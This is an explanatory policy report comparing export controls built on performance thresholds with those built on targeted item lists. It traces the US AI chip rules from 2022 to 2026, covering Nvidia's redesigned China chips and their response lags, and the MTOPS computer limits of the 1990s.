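# Export controls by performance threshold or by targeted list: speed, breadth and economic cost

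## What is an export control, and what are the two ways of drawing one?

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending specified goods, software or technology abroad. Most controls on civilian industry cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications, such as lasers, thermal cameras, machine tools and computers. Governments use them to keep rivals from buying what those rivals cannot yet make. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them, with China as the main target.

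An export control can cover every product that reaches a measured level of performance, or it can describe the items it covers one by one. The American rules on AI chips mostly use performance levels, while the rules on chipmaking equipment mostly describe particular items. The choice affects how quickly a control responds to new products, how much trade it stops and how well a government can defend it.

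### How the American licensing system works

The United States has occasionally limited exports since its earliest days, mostly during wars. The modern system dates from 1940, when Congress gave the President power over exports of military equipment, and a comprehensive peacetime law followed in 1949, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The current statute dates from 2018 and has no expiry date. Under it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the controls on dual-use goods. The State Department licenses most weapons exports, and the Treasury runs financial sanctions.

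The Export Administration Regulations, the rulebook of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), apply to nearly everything that leaves the country, but most shipments need no licence. Exporters start with the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. According to a BIS guide, the first digit gives one of ten categories, from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace (9). The letter after it gives one of five product groups, including finished equipment and components (A), production machinery (B) and software (D). Category 3 is electronics, so 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, covers electronics products, and 3B001, an entry for chipmaking tools, covers machines for producing electronics.

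Exporters usually classify their own goods by comparing a product's specifications with the technical parameters in the control list's entries, though they can also ask the manufacturer or request a ruling from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A product that matches no entry goes into a residual class called EAR99. According to BIS's *What is an ECCN?*, EAR99 goods need no licence in most situations, but they can still need one if the destination is embargoed, the buyer is suspect or the use is prohibited.

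Some shipments of listed goods qualify for a licence exception, which replaces the ordinary licence with lighter conditions. BIS created one in October 2023 for gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. An exporter has to apply to BIS at least 25 days before shipping such a chip to China, but needs no licence to ship it to most other destinations.

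The exporter files a full application for everything else. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review it, and a reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. Departments that disagree can appeal to successively higher interagency committees. The Congressional Research Service puts the limit for that process at 90 days, although requests for information can pause the count and the President has no deadline if a dispute reaches that level. A criminal violation of the rules carries a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both.

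When an export needs a licence, BIS decides whether to grant one under a separate review policy. These policies range from a presumption of approval, through case-by-case review, to a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. A few goods and destinations face a flat policy of denial. One product can fall under several policies. An example is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory placed beside an AI processor to supply it with data quickly. eCFR's *Regional stability*, the section of the federal regulations that covers AI chips, sets a presumption of approval when a foreign company with no Chinese parent wants this memory for a site in China, but a presumption of denial when a Chinese company wants it.

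The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore loosen or tighten a control without changing the list. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to send Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Among other conditions, a laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they ship, and sales to China and Macau may not exceed half of the product's American sales. The H200 still needs a licence, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because companies apply more readily when refusal is not the default.

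Enforcement can also differ from the written rules. The regulations still contain a worldwide licence requirement for the most capable AI chips, but the Trump administration announced on 15 May 2025 that it would no longer enforce that requirement (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026).

### Goods made abroad, and other governments' lists

A control that stopped at the American border would be easy to avoid, since a buyer could order the same goods from a factory elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2011) bring foreign-made goods under American jurisdiction if they are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if they come from a plant that is itself such a product. A minimum-content rule, known as de minimis and set out in the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*,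 generally covers a foreign product when controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is going to one of a few heavily sanctioned countries. For certain chipmaking machines bound for China the minimum is zero, so a single American integrated circuit is enough to bring the machine under US rules, unless the supplier's country qualifies for an exclusion.

Other governments keep their own control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates the lists for conventional arms and dual-use goods. It started work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, the Western embargo committee of the Cold War. Its 42 member states agree common lists, but each state writes them into its own law and decides alone whether to grant a licence. The Plenary, the Arrangement's decision-making body, normally meets once a year, in December, and takes every decision by consensus, according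 to the Arrangement's *About Us* page.

The consensus rule gives every member, including Russia, a veto. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), attributes the failure of several proposed additions to a Russian veto. In response, the European Union and a growing number of states adopted the blocked controls on their own. Members must still write agreed items into national law. The Plenary finished its 2025 meeting on 4 December, and the European Commission announced the matching update of the EU list more than nine months later, on 14 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

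### One new chip under both designs

A performance threshold covers every product at or above a measured level of performance, regardless of its maker or name. A targeted item list covers only the items that the rule describes individually, often with narrow technical parameters.

Suppose a company launches a new data-centre chip on 1 March with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000. TPP is the American measure of a chip's computing power, and one of the limits in the real rule is 4,800. Under a threshold at that level, the chip needs a licence for export to China from the day it goes on sale, even if nobody at BIS has heard of it. The company's own engineers calculate its TPP and classify it as controlled.

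Now suppose the government had instead listed the four most capable chips on the market the year before. The new chip is not on the list, so the company can lawfully ship it to China on 1 March. The control covers the chip only after an official notices it, learns its specifications, persuades the other departments and publishes an amendment. Publishing can be quick, because the 2018 statute lets BIS issue such rules without advance notice or public comment, and the H200 rule took effect on the day it appeared. Most of the delay probably comes from noticing the chip and getting the departments to agree, and the company can keep selling it throughout.

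In this situation, the regulations allow BIS to place an emerging technology in a temporary class, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, while officials work out a permanent entry. The control lapses after one year, according to the eCFR, unless BIS extends it or writes the permanent entry. This shortens the wait, but someone still has to identify the item.

If the new chip has a TPP of 4,700, the list has the advantage. A threshold of 4,800 alone does not cover the chip, although a buyer would hardly notice the difference in use. Officials working from a list could add it. Nvidia designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, to stay below the limits that BIS had set in October 2022. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warning that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line, "I'm going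 to control it the very next day". She was in effect promising to supplement a threshold with the methods of a list. But BIS did not cover the A800 and H800 until it revised the rule in October 2023, a year after the original.

### Why most rules are mixtures

Most real controls combine the two designs. Entries on an itemised list also contain numerical thresholds. Licence requirements under the American entry for certain thermal cameras, for example, depend on whether the camera records more than 60 frames a second and whether its sensor has more than 111,000 elements. The entry covers new cameras of that type without an amendment, so even a narrow list can cover future products of the kind it describes, though not a different device that does the same job.

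Thresholds carry exclusions. In October 2023 BIS wanted to cover weaker data-centre chips, which a buyer can use in large numbers to train AI models, and officials probably meant to do this by lowering the TPP limit from 4,800 to 1,600. According to CSET's analysis, that change alone would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips, which the government did not want to restrict. BIS therefore added a test of performance density (TPP divided by chip area) and a test of purpose. A data-centre chip now needs a regular licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres never needs a regular licence, whatever its performance.

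The H200 rule of January 2026 combines a performance threshold with a closed set of existing products. It allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, but only if they were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. A chip launched a month later with identical figures would not qualify.

A practical way to place a rule between the two extremes is to ask how many kinds of future product it will cover without an amendment. The more it will cover, the closer it is to a pure threshold.

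### Destination and buyer are separate choices

*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) sorts American controls into four kinds: those based on the control list, those based on the end user, those based on the end use, and those on services such as technical support. The list-based category is broader than a targeted item list because it includes performance thresholds, which BIS writes into the Commerce Control List. The Entity List names foreign organisations rather than goods.

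Licence requirements also vary by country, and the combination can matter more than the chip. CSET worked through several cases under the rules of October 2023:

| Chip | Destination | Buyer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (data centre) | China | Any | Denial |
| Nvidia H100 | Saudi Arabia | Subsidiary of Alibaba (Chinese) | Denial |
| Nvidia H100 | Saudi Arabia | Subsidiary of OVHcloud (French) | Approval |
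| Nvidia H100 | Germany | Subsidiary of Tencent (Chinese) | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming) | China | Any | Expedited licence |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | Vietnam | Subsidiary of Baidu (Chinese) | No licence needed |

The H100 has the same TPP in all four of its rows. The October 2023 rules also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, which made them much broader regardless of where the performance threshold was set. When a control is costly or lets restricted goods through, the problem may therefore be which countries or buyers it covers, and describing the goods differently would not fix that.

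### Two kinds of error and three tests

A control is over-inclusive when it covers harmless goods and under-inclusive when it misses harmful ones. The lower TPP limit would have been over-inclusive on its own, since it covered old chips and gaming cards. The October 2022 limits were under-inclusive, because BIS itself concluded that chips designed to comply with them could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Lists most obviously err by leaving goods out, but they also accumulate entries that no longer matter. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), member states removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems from the lists because they no longer saw any military significance in them.

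This report compares the two designs on three tests. The first is response lag, the time between a new product or workaround reaching the market and a control that covers it. Under the threshold, the lag is zero for the imaginary chip with a TPP of 6,000, but for the one at 4,700 it lasts until BIS rewrites the rule.

The cost to domestic and allied firms includes lost sales and compliance work. Much of it depends on what officials call foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer can get enough of a comparable product elsewhere. If so, the exporter loses a customer while the rival can still get the product. American companies were already making this complaint in the 1960s, when US controls were stricter than COCOM's and European and Japanese competitors could sell products that American companies could not. Since 1969, Congress has required the government to take foreign availability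 into account.

Ease of justification is harder to measure. A government has to explain to legislators, allies and trading partners why a product needs a licence, and an explanation that persuades one may not persuade another. The Wassenaar Arrangement describes its controls as not directed against any state or group of states. The American chip controls were aimed at China from the start. As Allen and Goldston point out, the controls concentrated on items outside the multilateral lists, so Washington had to make the case for them to each government separately.

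## How does the AI chip threshold work, and how have chipmakers designed around it?

BIS issued the first version of the performance threshold for AI chips on 7 October 2022. Nvidia, the American company that supplies most of these chips, redesigned its products for China to fall just below the limits, and did so again after BIS rewrote the limits. Each redesign depended on one or two numbers that exporters calculate under the rule.

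### How to score a chip

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The basic step is a multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Total processing performance (TPP) combines the number of these steps a chip can do with the length of the numbers it works on. The current formula comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

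TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles this number because the industry counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Datasheets normally include the doubling already, so an engineer can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a plain count of operations would depend on which format the manufacturer chose to advertise. Multiplying by bit length mostly removes this dependence. NVIDIA's *A100 datasheet* lists 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers and 1,248 trillion on 4-bit numbers, and all three give a TPP of 4,992. The 64-bit figure of 19.5 trillion gives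 a TPP of only 1,248. When formats give different TPPs, the highest one counts.

The same datasheet also lists figures twice as large for "sparse" tables, in which the chip can skip many of the entries because they are zero. BIS counts only the figures for dense tables. With the sparse figures, the A100's TPP would be 9,984.

BIS uses the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, whether or not any real program reaches it, and does not run its own tests. If a product contains several processors, the exporter adds up their scores. According to CSET, the sum includes all the processors on one circuit board, so a company cannot avoid the limit by dividing a large chip into small ones and mounting them side by side.

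Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. NVIDIA gives the A100's die size as 826 square millimetres, for a density of about 6.0. For the H100, its successor, Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs* lists 1,979 trillion sparse 16-bit operations per second and a die of 814 square millimetres. The dense rate is half that, about 990 trillion, so the H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a density of about 19.4. Newer factories fit more computing power into the same area, so density is a rough guide to how modern a chip is.

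The area includes only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors, which in practice means silicon made with processes of about 16 nanometres or below. It excludes memory stacked beside the processor. A designer therefore cannot lower a chip's density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package.

A chip's designer can calculate its TPP and density in minutes, but a foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, may not be able to. CSET reports that foundries have no technology for screening design files for either measure and rely mainly on what customers tell them. In October 2023 BIS gave foundries a cruder test. If a product will have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the foundry has to investigate further. The A100 has 54.2 billion transistors, so BIS may well have had that chip in mind.

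### October 2022: two conditions at once

The chip entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect on 21 October 2022. Under this entry, a chip needed a licence for China only if it had a computing score (later called TPP) of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data rate was the total across all the chip's connections in both directions, excluding traffic to ordinary working memory.

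BIS defined the computing condition so broadly that it covered graphics processors, purpose-built AI chips and even devices that were hardly on the market, such as processors that compute with light or analogue signals.

The A100 narrowly met both conditions. Its TPP of 4,992 was 4% above the limit, and NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips, ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS probably chose the numbers to cover this chip. The H100 far exceeded the computing limit and, according to Nvidia, had an interconnect bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second.

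Measuring interconnect made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once that constantly exchange partial results. If the connections are slow, the processors spend part of their time waiting.

The control's weakness was that it covered only chips that met both conditions. A company could avoid it by reducing just one of the two figures, and could choose the one that mattered less to customers. Reducing computing power would have made the chip slower at everything. Nvidia reduced the interconnect speed instead. It began selling the A800 in November 2022 and the H800 in March 2023, each with an interconnect of 400 gigabytes per second. Both kept the full speed of the original chips in the number formats that AI developers use.

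| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Interconnect (GB/s) | Licence for China, October 2022 rule | Licence for China, October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |

Under the threshold then in force, Nvidia could sell the H800 to China without a licence for most of 2023, although it needed one for the A100, which had less than a third of the H800's computing power.

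The BIS rule limited how Nvidia could reduce interconnect speed. It covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the controlled speed, so a software lock that customers could later remove would not have been enough.

Engineers can work around a slower connection by dividing a model so that the chips exchange less data, or by sending data while the processors are doing other calculations. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Exports of the H800 had required a licence for a year by then, but a new export control doesn't apply to chips that customers already have.

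### October 2023: density and a data-centre test

BIS could have covered the A800 and H800 simply by dropping the interconnect condition, since both had a TPP above 4,800. It did drop the condition, but it also extended the control to weaker data-centre chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. The revised entry, 3A090, has two paragraphs, each with two ways to qualify:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chip bound for China |
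|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | Regular licence |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Regular licence |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice |

The density test covers some chips that the TPP threshold of 4,800 would miss. If a company divided the A100 design into three equal chips and sold them on separate boards, each would have a TPP of 1,664, but its density would still be about 6.0. Each chip would therefore need a regular licence under paragraph a.2. If the company divided the design into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and fall outside the entry altogether. BIS presumably thought that chips this small would be too inconvenient to combine in the numbers required.

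A single TPP limit of 1,600, which corresponds to 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second, would have been far too low for gaming chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) calculates a TPP of about 5,285 for the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming chip. The limit would have covered even some gaming chips with less than a third of that power.

Density helped exclude old data-centre chips but not gaming chips, which come from modern factories and are dense too. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip released in 2017, has a TPP of about 2,000 and a density of about 2.5, so its TPP is above 1,600 but the chip falls outside all four rows of the table. For gaming chips, BIS needed the data-centre test. The entry does not cover them until their TPP reaches 4,800, and above that level exporters need only give advance notice.

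According to CSET, officials and lawyers apply this test by looking at the chip's features, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and at the company's press releases and datasheets, so a chip's legal status depends partly on how its maker advertises it. The test does not consider how the buyer plans to use the chip. Gupta and colleagues cite reports of Chinese companies using RTX 3090 and 4090 gaming cards for AI. Nvidia's software prevents gaming cards from exchanging data directly, which makes them less useful in large groups, but in June 2024 the startup Tiny Corp released modified software that removed this restriction on the 4090.

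Nvidia also redesigned the 4090 for China. The RTX 4090D, introduced at the end of December 2023, has enough of its processor disabled to bring the TPP just under 4,800. A gaming chip below that level does not require notice.

The advance-notice route is Notified Advanced Computing, a licence exception that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in October 2023. An exporter shipping to China needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment under it. BIS and the other departments review the notice during the 25-day wait, after which the government's tracking system shows either a refusal or the confirmation number the exporter needs for customs. The exception is not available for military buyers or uses. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), BIS split the exception in two, keeping the original name for shipments that require notice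 and creating a second exception for those that do not.

This middle tier let BIS extend controls to weaker chips without a full licensing process for every chip. Officials could see who was buying them and stop a sale if they objected. But exporters did not know what would lead to an objection, because BIS had not published a standard for its reviews.

### Where exporters asked for a list

The performance threshold also applied to products that contain AI chips. In 2022 BIS covered anything elsewhere on the control list that met or exceeded the chip limits, which could include a server or encryption equipment. Exporters complained that this was burdensome and perhaps impossible to apply, because they had to check unrelated products against the chip criteria. BIS agreed. In 2023 it kept the same performance test but identified nine existing entries that could contain such products and added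 a paragraph to each, so that exporters knew which entries to check.

Another company made a similar request about the separate control on goods for Chinese supercomputers. It asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to publish a list of known supercomputer sites, because a computer centre might be below the supercomputer threshold when an exporter delivers equipment, and the operator might later upgrade it past the threshold without telling anyone. BIS answered that it would keep adding such organisations to the Entity List as it identified them, and that exporters should watch for warning signs in the meantime.

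Both complaints concern the cost of finding out what a threshold covers. A chip designer already knows its product's TPP, but a distributor with thousands of products, or a supplier selling ordinary equipment to a computer centre, may have to collect information it would not otherwise need. For such companies a list is cheaper to follow, though the government has to compile it.

BIS also had to correct the calculation itself after companies pointed out that the 2022 text allowed several ways of counting operations. One likely source of confusion was that BIS had defined bit length by the longest number going into or coming out of an operation. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, which on a literal reading would double the score. The 2023 formula uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

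### The H20

Press reports of a new Nvidia chip for China, the H20, appeared in November 2023, within weeks of the revised rule. Nvidia began taking orders for it in early 2024. Its published specifications give 148 trillion dense operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both produce the same score:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20 uses the same die as the H100, with much of the computing circuitry disabled. Its density is therefore 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

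The H20 is just outside both bands in paragraph b. The first starts at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 is 32 points, or 1.3%, below that. The second starts at a density of 3.2, and the H20 is about 9% below that. Under this entry, Nvidia could sell the chip to China without getting a licence or notifying BIS.

The two limits also explain why Nvidia would use such a large piece of silicon for a slow chip. To get as much computing power as possible without giving notice, a company would aim for a TPP just below 2,400. Keeping the density below 3.2 at that level requires a die larger than 750 square millimetres (2,400 ÷ 3.2). The H100's die is large enough, and disabling some of its circuits lowers the TPP without reducing the area, since the whole die still counts. A smaller, cheaper die with the same performance would have been too dense to avoid notice under paragraph b.2.

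The V100 is in the same region, which BIS had left uncovered for discontinued chips. These are slow for their size because they come from older factories. The H20 had similar TPP and density because Nvidia had deliberately slowed down a modern chip, so those two measures alone could not distinguish it from the V100.

The H20 was much stronger in the features that the formula leaves out. BIS no longer measured interconnect speed, so Nvidia could restore it to 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100. The H20 also had more memory than the usual H100 (96 gigabytes, up from 80) and more memory bandwidth (about 4,000 gigabytes per second, up from about 3,350).

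Memory bandwidth matters most when a finished model is answering questions. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each, or 70 gigabytes, an H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds to read them all, which limits it to 57 tokens per second for a single user. An H100 needs about 21 milliseconds, which limits it to 48. A data centre normally handles many users together and reads the parameters once for the whole group, which makes computing power more important and restores the H100's advantage. Even so, the gap between the two chips was much smaller for this work than the gap in their TPP.

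The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training. It has about 15% of the H100's TPP, so it would take nearly seven H20s to match the peak computing power of one H100. BIS had justified the 2023 revision mainly as a way to keep China from training advanced models, and the formula suits that purpose better than it suits limiting China's ability to run them. In December 2024, BIS began to control high-bandwidth memory sold separately, but memory already built into the H20 did not add to the chip's score.

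### How long the gaps lasted

The table gives the response lag for each redesigned chip, counted from its first sales.

| Rule or chip | Start | Date a new control covered the chip | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chip rule | Issued 7 October 2022; chip entry in force 21 October | – | – |
| A800 | November 2022 | 17 November 2023 | About 12 months |
| H800 | March 2023 | 17 November 2023 | About 8 months |
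| Revised chip rule | Issued 17 October 2023; in force 17 November | – | – |
| RTX 4090D (gaming) | December 2023 | Not covered by the 2023 threshold | – |
| H20 | Early 2024 | April 2025 | About 14 months |

These figures use the general effective date of the 2023 rule. Nvidia told investors that the government had applied the new requirement to its most powerful data-centre chips from 23 October 2023. Using that date would shorten the first two lags by less than four weeks. The H20 lag ended when the government told Nvidia by letter that the chip needed a licence, which did not require BIS to rewrite the threshold.

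Nvidia moved faster than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) each time. The A800 was available about a month after the first rule, although the government had warned Nvidia in August 2022 that the A100 and H100 would need licences. Nvidia already had a finished chip to modify and a large market to keep. BIS had to establish that the modified chips were a problem, then find limits that would cover them without covering too much else. BIS says it worked extensively with its technical advisory committees on the new parameters.

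BIS gave companies 30 days before most of the 2023 rule took effect. Some had asked for longer, but BIS replied that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. Buyers can also stockpile during the months officials spend working on a revision, because they can see that one is likely.

Raimondo gave her warning about redesigned chips on 2 December 2023, when the H20 was already known from press reports. She promised to act the next day, but Nvidia still launched the chip and sold it for more than a year. Chipmakers probably did learn from the warning that a design just below the threshold might soon be restricted.

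According to CSET, the Biden administration expected at the time of the 2023 revision to update the rules every year. If new chips arrived at random, an annual update would follow each launch by six months on average. But a company can launch a redesigned chip soon after an update, when it has the most time before the next one. This would roughly explain lags of 8 to 14 months.

The long delays arose only for products that Nvidia had designed to fall below the limits, not for new chips well above the threshold. The H200, which Nvidia announced in November 2023, has the same processor as the H100 and faster memory. Its TPP was therefore about 15,800, and it needed a licence for China from the start.

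### How much the redesigned chips mattered

The best early evidence on the H20 comes from Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent published the model's parameters and training code, and said in its notes that it had trained the model on H20s. According to Gupta and colleagues, Hunyuan-Large was then the largest open model of its type and performed at the level of the best open models on several standard tests, in a comparison that included Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2.

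The researchers also checked the code for clues about the hardware. It used a communications library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a method of exchanging data that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products. These clues narrowed the possibilities to a few recent data-centre chips, but the researchers could not use them to tell an H20 from an A100 or H100. The identification therefore depends on Tencent's statement. Tencent had a reason to name a chip it could buy lawfully, but it had openly named the A100 in its notes on another model that year.

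Tencent used several techniques to get more out of the H20. Hunyuan-Large is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts, only some of which are used for any given input, so each step takes less computing. Tencent also used Microsoft software to spread the model's data across many chips. The H20's large memory also helped, letting Tencent avoid a common workaround for chips with too little memory.

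Gupta and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware performance are "deeply flawed" because better software can make up for weaker chips. Their evidence shows only that a well-funded company could train a competitive model, by the standards of late 2024, on chips it could buy without a licence. They do not report how many H20s Tencent used, how long the training took or what it cost, and they do not compare it with training the same model on H100s. Their evidence would look the same even if the control had made training several times more expensive.

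They also overstate the H20's performance, putting it at three-quarters of the H100's and citing a technology news article for the figure. The published specifications give about 15% on dense 16-bit arithmetic, which is closer to what training requires.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) view the threshold more favourably in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of how governments might verify agreements about AI chips. They write that the October 2023 definition "appears to have successfully covered the relevant chips", and that widespread smuggling then replaced legal ways around the rule. If buyers were willing to break the law to get controlled chips, the legal ones were presumably a poor substitute, at least for some purposes. By this reasoning, the smuggling shows that enforcement failed and suggests that BIS had set the threshold in roughly the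 right place.

Aarne and Petrie make the point in a single sentence, however, and the H20 does not fit it well. Chipmakers had continued to redesign chips legally after 2023, and the government acted against the H20 in the month their study appeared. Their claim is more convincing for the chips best suited to training the largest models, but much less so for running models, where the H20's memory made up for much of its lost computing power.

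They also answer the argument about software. Techniques that let a developer do more with weak chips usually help a developer with strong chips too, so whoever has more computing power should stay ahead. This is a reasonable defence of the threshold if the aim is to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, but not if it is to keep China from reaching a particular military capability, because more efficient software reduces the computing power needed to get there. BIS gave both reasons in 2023, when it said it wanted to stop China from surpassing the American military and to keep AI models from improving China's weapons.

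## What happens to a fixed threshold as hardware gets faster?

As hardware improves, a fixed performance threshold covers more ordinary products each year, because office PCs eventually become as fast as old supercomputers. It also holds the target country further behind, because the best product that country can buy stays the same while the best product on the market gets faster.

American officials struggled with the first effect throughout the 1990s while controlling exports of powerful computers to China, Russia and other countries. They raised the limit seven times between 1994 and 2002, nearly a thousandfold in all. The AI chip rules have produced both effects within a few years.

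### The computer limits of the 1990s

Officials set the limit in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like an AI chip's TPP, a computer's MTOPS rating is a theoretical peak that the manufacturer calculates. In 1993 the government treated a 195-MTOPS machine as a supercomputer. Five years later William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told senators that the average desktop PC was more powerful than that (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999).

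In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. The details below come from *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

| Tier | Countries | Licence requirement from January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | None |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Poland, South Africa and most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
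| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for all buyers; from 2,000 MTOPS for buyers with military or weapons links |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Near-total embargo |

For tier 3, the rule combined a threshold with a test of the buyer. Exporters of computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS had to decide whether a customer was civilian, which was hard in China without intelligence that only the government had. From January 1996 to September 1997, companies sent 77 of these computers to China without individual licences. In the same period, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American machines, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $8.5 million.

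The higher limits removed most of the licensing work. Applications fell from 459 in fiscal year 1995 to 125 in 1997, and approvals fell from 395 to 42, although GAO cautions that the new limits may not explain the whole change. Officials had refused only one application in 1995, which makes the old limit look far too low, but it may also have discouraged companies from applying for sales they expected officials to block.

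The next revision took three and a half years, and then four came in two and a half years:

| Date of change | Limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Months since the previous change |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 23 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 42 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 7 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 6 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 5 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 12 |

The limit for military buyers rose from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS in January 2000, and from August 2000 both groups had the same limit.

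During the long wait before 1999, the threshold began to cover ordinary goods. By October 1999 Motorola and AMD were selling single processors rated at 2,469 and 2,130 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). A computer with just one of these chips exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, which stayed in force for military buyers until January 2000.

Officials based the new limits on companies' forecasts of what they would soon sell. The 1999 limits of 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS roughly matched the 6,250 and 12,251 MTOPS that Intel expected computers with four and eight of its Pentium processors to reach by July 2000. The August 2000 limit of 28,000 MTOPS was slightly above the performance of an eight-processor machine that the industry expected early in 2001.

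### A test for whether any limit makes sense

The administration based its 1996 limits largely on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. In that study, *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that computer controls make sense only if three premises hold: important national security problems require powerful computers, countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on such problems, and something about the computers makes it possible to control them.

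The researchers turned these premises into a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the performance level below which control no longer works, either because the target countries build such machines themselves or because too many are in circulation. To estimate it, they considered how many units companies sold, how small the machines were, how easily users could upgrade them and how many resellers handled them. They assumed that a product's market takes up to two years after launch to mature. By then the first owners are replacing their machines, and the manufacturer may not know where the old ones go.

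The upper bound comes from military needs. It is the performance required by the least demanding important application that still lies above the lower bound. A limit is tenable if it falls between the two:

lower bound < limit ≤ upper bound

A threshold below this range burdens exporters without stopping anyone, while one above it allows the export of machines that a rival needs for a military task the government wanted to prevent. If no threshold avoids both problems, at least one premise has failed.

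The researchers put the lower bound for mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found a group of military research uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of operational uses, such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, starting at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore passed the test. But they expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. On that forecast, a limit of 7,000 would fail within about two years, and the government would have to give up controlling the first group of uses and, later, the second.

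Goodman and colleagues therefore recommended recalculating both bounds at least every 12 months. They observed that the government tended to put off reviews until it was under heavy pressure from industry. The administration then left the 7,000 limit in place until July 1999.

### GAO's objections and the defence

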